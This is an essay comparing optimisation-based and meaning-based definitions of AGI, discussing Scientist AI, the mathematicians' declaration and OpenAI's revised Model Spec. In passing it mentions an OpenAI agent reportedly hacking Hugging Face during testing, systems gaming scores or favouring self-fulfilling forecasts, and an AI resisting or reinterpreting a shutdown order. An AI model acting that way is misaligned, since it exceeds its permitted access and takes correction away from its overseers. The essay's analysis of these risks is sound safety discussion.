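A language model that carries out almost any request can serve many goals, but it may have none of its own. The definition of intelligence determines whether it needs its own goals to count as AGI.

Under the optimisation definition, an AGI is a system that can pursue almost any goal in almost any domain at least as well as people can. It hardly matters whether the goal comes from a user, from its builders or from an accident of training. Researchers measure progress by results, such as how many kinds of work the system can do. A system whose goal is to make paperclips qualifies if it can learn chemistry, negotiate a lease and do whatever else making paperclips requires. To make an AGI safe, builders have to choose a good goal and make sure that the system really has it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website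 of *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody has a simple score for this that a system couldn't learn to game.

Under the meaning definition, an AGI is a system that forms its own concepts and interprets its own aims. Good test results are only evidence that a system does this, and a tester would want to rule out memorisation. The system's safety depends on where its meanings come from. If Villarreal is right that a machine learns what one ought to do from the people around it, builders should pay attention to its training text, its users and its later experience.

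Human culture is a rather vague safeguard, though. The writing that language models learn from includes condolence letters, but also swindlers' memoirs and propaganda manuals, and something has to determine which of these a model acts on. Later experience can also change what an agent means by a word. An agent that spent years working for a ruthless debt collector might come to use "fair" as its colleagues do. Someone who holds the meaning definition therefore has a particular reason to keep checking a system after its release.

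### Definitions in use

Most current definitions of AGI concern results. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects several of them. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether it can go into an average American home and make coffee.

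Each of these tests depends on a view of what is worth doing. The charter's definition leaves out bringing up one's own children, because nobody pays for it. A successful swindler would pass Suleyman's test, and so would a lucky gambler, since someone who stakes $100,000 at fair odds for a $1 million payout wins one time in ten. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think no definition can avoid such judgments, because calling something "intelligent" both describes and praises it, as calling it "healthy" does.

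They also question what they call the instrumentality thesis, the idea that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. Intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Builders who used this definition would try to make machines that could disagree with the goals people gave them.

This is a real choice about what to build. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the instrumentality thesis as another name for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Someone could accept the instrumentality thesis as a definition of intelligence and still think, as Jessica Taylor does, that an agent's goals usually change as it gets better at planning. A machine that can reject bad goals can also reject good ones, so this ability would make people safer only if the machine had sound judgement.

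*What The F∗ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) combines parts of both definitions. It defines an AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to plan and perform useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gaining knowledge against using it. Bennett thinks this requires motives.

Bennett also objects to assessing software separately from its body and surroundings. He expresses the objection with the formula f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which turns the behaviour into success (1) or failure (0). Suppose two robots are meant to turn left, and the same program gives the command "left" in both. One turns left, but the other turns right because its wires are crossed. The program succeeds in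 the first robot and fails in the second, so f₁ alone doesn't determine whether it succeeds.

The point about hardware is sound, and it applies to language models, which can do far more with a web browser and a bank account than without them. But Bennett also treats a system's purpose as what it does. If a robot kept knocking over vases, doing so would then be part of its purpose, whereas safety engineers need to be able to say that the robot is failing at the purpose they gave it.

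Bennett also predicted that models that rely on scale, such as GPT-4, would always struggle with novelty, because there are few examples of anything new. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence that such models do not always struggle with it. However, Bennett expected AGI to combine these models with search, and thousands of agents working on one problem are partly a form of search.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks AI became general years ago. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book on intelligence, he dates the change to when engineers began training language models to predict unlabelled text and then using them interactively. Earlier programs each had a fixed task, but people could ask a language model to attempt anything they could describe. He compares this with ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Later computers were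 enormously faster, but the difference was one of degree. He therefore sees no principled place to set a threshold for AGI.

His argument establishes breadth more than skill. A system that attempted everything and did most of it badly would be general in his sense, but most people who ask about AGI want to know how well it works. He explains the source of skill more usefully, describing language models as compressed distillations of humanity's collective intelligence. In one study he mentions, most people couldn't correctly draw a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain, even if they owned one. But some people can, and a model can learn from what they have written.

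He even suggests that a powerful enough handwriting recogniser could hold a philosophical conversation if it were trained on enough handwritten treatises. The same network would presumably be much worse at this if it had seen only shopping lists. What a predictor comes to understand therefore depends on whose writing it learns to predict, as we would expect under the meaning definition.

### Why one scale may not be enough

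The usual story of AI progress goes from narrow AI to human-level AGI and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by goals but want to drop this story, because it assumes that everything intelligent fits on one scale. Some invented marks out of 100 illustrate the difficulty:

| | Programming | Proving theorems | Running a household | Average with equal weights | Average if the household counts for half |
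|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68 | 56 |
| Person | 50 | 40 | 90 | 60 | 68 |

Neither weighting is obviously wrong, so whether the system has reached the person's level depends on how much weight we give to running a household. A system would come out ahead under every weighting only if it did at least as well at everything. Bennett's comparison works like this, since one system counts as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. This avoids weights but leaves most pairs of systems unranked. Taken literally, it also means that a machine wouldn't count as an artificial scientist if human scientists could do a single thing that it couldn't.

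Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. For example, a change to a picture that is too small for people to see can make an image classifier give it a completely different label. In experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people don't notice. This counts against critics who take such errors as proof that a classifier has learned no real concepts. People also make strange errors when they see optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

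The reverse mistake is to rely on one impressive result. IQ puzzles may be a fair guide to a person's other abilities, but the evidence for this comes only from humans, so a machine with an excellent IQ score might be able to do little else.

This is a convincing case against a single scale, but it also raises a problem about meaning. If a classifier recognises dogs by features that people can't see, its concept of a dog is not quite ours, even if the two agree on nearly every photograph. An instruction about dogs could then apply to different things for the person who gives it and the machine that carries it out, and good results on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal the difference.

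### The mathematicians' declaration

For most of the history of mathematics, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly understood something new. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI is breaking this connection. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solve a famous problem, others usually spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student can follow it in a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce answers faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them.

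OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem gives little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide, according to the Hindustan Times article *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, compares this to being dropped on the summit of Mount Everest from the air, which is very different from climbing it.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems, including those they fail to solve. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. One part of the theorem is that the difference between two positive cubes is never itself a cube. As far as he can remember, he wrote down differences between successive cubes, and then differences between those differences:

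- **Cubes:** 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- **First differences:** 7, 19, 37, 61
- **Second differences:** 12, 18, 24
- **Third differences:** 6, 6

The last row is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. With fourth powers, one more round of subtraction always gives 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. He hadn't proved the theorem, but when his teachers reached the subject years later, he understood it much better because he had found the pattern himself.

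Even so, Gowers didn't sign the declaration. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks having both kinds has been good for mathematics, and he doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their attitude is wrong. Legg and Hutter also treat understanding as a means, but they were defining intelligence, while Gowers is describing what people enjoy.

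Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains further objections. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. For example, the classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that long before AI arrived, universities were rewarding people for the number of papers they published. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proofs without acquiring a mathematician's other abilities.

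Doğan's question is important because the declaration is mainly about human understanding. A machine could understand its own proof but explain it badly, or never be asked to explain it, so the declaration gives little evidence about what machines understand. It also doesn't refute the optimisation definition, whose supporters could say that the companies pursued the wrong goal and achieved it. But it does give a reason not to treat solved problems as proof of AGI under the meaning definition, because a link between success and understanding that was reliable in people may not hold in machines.

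### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would understand the world without trying to achieve anything in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would answer with probabilities and take several theories into account to avoid overconfidence in any one.

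Suppose that three theories about a new drug fit the evidence, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. According to the first, the drug has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. The other two put the chance at 5 per cent and 60 per cent. The system would then answer:

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.14

Scientist AI would estimate a 14 per cent chance of harm, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would estimate 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

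Such a system would have semantic meaning, because its theories would be about the world, but no foundational meaning, because nothing would matter to it. Bennett would presumably deny that it was a scientist, since an artificial scientist needs motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that nobody can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, because good prediction requires steering. This applies to thinking as well as to experiments, since a mind needs a strategy for deciding what to think about and in what order.

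This is a good reason to doubt that Scientist AI could avoid steering entirely. But a system can steer its own reasoning without steering the world. The chess program Stockfish chooses which lines of play to examine, and nobody worries that it will take over other computers to examine more. People could also carry out the experiments that Scientist AI suggested, and refuse any that looked dangerous. The objection becomes stronger as the questions get harder. A system that ran its own laboratory, wrote its own tools and looked for more computing power to reduce its uncertainty would be doing most of the things that make agents dangerous.

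Predictions can also affect what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to favour self-fulfilling ones. Its builders could reduce the problem by scoring it only on events that have already happened, which its answers can't influence.

It is harder to stop users from turning a predictor into an agent. Somebody could list a thousand possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each one was to bankrupt a rival, carry out the most promising and start again. The predictor would still have no goal, but the user and predictor together would pursue one. The safety of Scientist AI therefore depends partly on who can use it and for what.

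### Instructions as evidence of what people value

OpenAI gives its models an aim but leaves them to interpret much of its content. Its Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

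Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which someone who has mentioned wanting predictable working hours asks a model to compare job offers. The model may consider that remark, but it should state this assumption so the person can correct it.

A model could go wrong by following instructions too literally or by interpreting them too freely. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage about both dangers. Literal obedience fails in situations nobody foresaw, while a model that "privately decides" what people really want takes the decision away from them. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret sending it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

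This is much like the machine Loosemore's supporters had in mind, which treats its programmers' words as evidence of what they want. Under the optimisation definition, the goal is whatever people value, and better predictions help the model find it. Under the meaning definition, the model's understanding of this goal depends on concepts it has learned from people, so that understanding may change as the model learns more.

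Understanding a user better won't always settle what a model should do. In a case thezvi discusses, a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under the new rules, the model should order the cake only if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. In thezvi's view, people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. The user has both wishes, so even a model that understood them perfectly would need a rule for choosing between the two.

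OpenAI also removed earlier advice to love humanity and be curious, and thezvi thinks it was wrong to treat this as a matter of style. Supporters of the meaning definition might agree, because they would expect such broad ideas to affect how a model interprets narrower rules, though experiments would need to test this.

The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company's current models don't fully meet them. OpenAI revised the Spec after the disclosure that, during testing, one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of the optimisation definition would add that describing the right aims is easier than building a model that meets them.

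### What holds under either definition

Neither definition gives builders a reason to rely on intelligence alone to produce good goals. Equally skilled optimisers can pursue opposite goals, and equally perceptive interpreters may have learned from very different people. Intelligence would be enough only if understanding led every mind to the same good goals, which neither definition implies.

Precautions should depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. In the table of invented marks, the AI system scores lower than the person if running a household counts for half the total, but it might still be able to write software that breaks into banks. A government that waited for AI to reach "human level" before taking precautions could easily act too late.

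Testers also need to examine a system's aims separately from its abilities. A model may be able to explain why something is cheating and still do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning about relying on a single test seems to apply to aims too, since a model that behaves honestly when it writes software may not be honest when it manages money.

Somebody has to choose a system's goal or the material it learns from, and at present a few companies choose both. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many more people to help decide which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. The mathematicians' declaration supports their position, because OpenAI's agents did what the company wanted and many mathematicians still objected.

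People also need to be able to correct a system and switch it off. An optimiser with the wrong goal has a reason to resist. A system that interprets its instructions might conclude that an engineer who orders a shutdown late at night is only tired and doesn't mean it. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section, which thezvi welcomes, that instructs models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI generally wants its models to look beyond the literal words of an instruction, but they would probably be safer taking a shutdown order literally.
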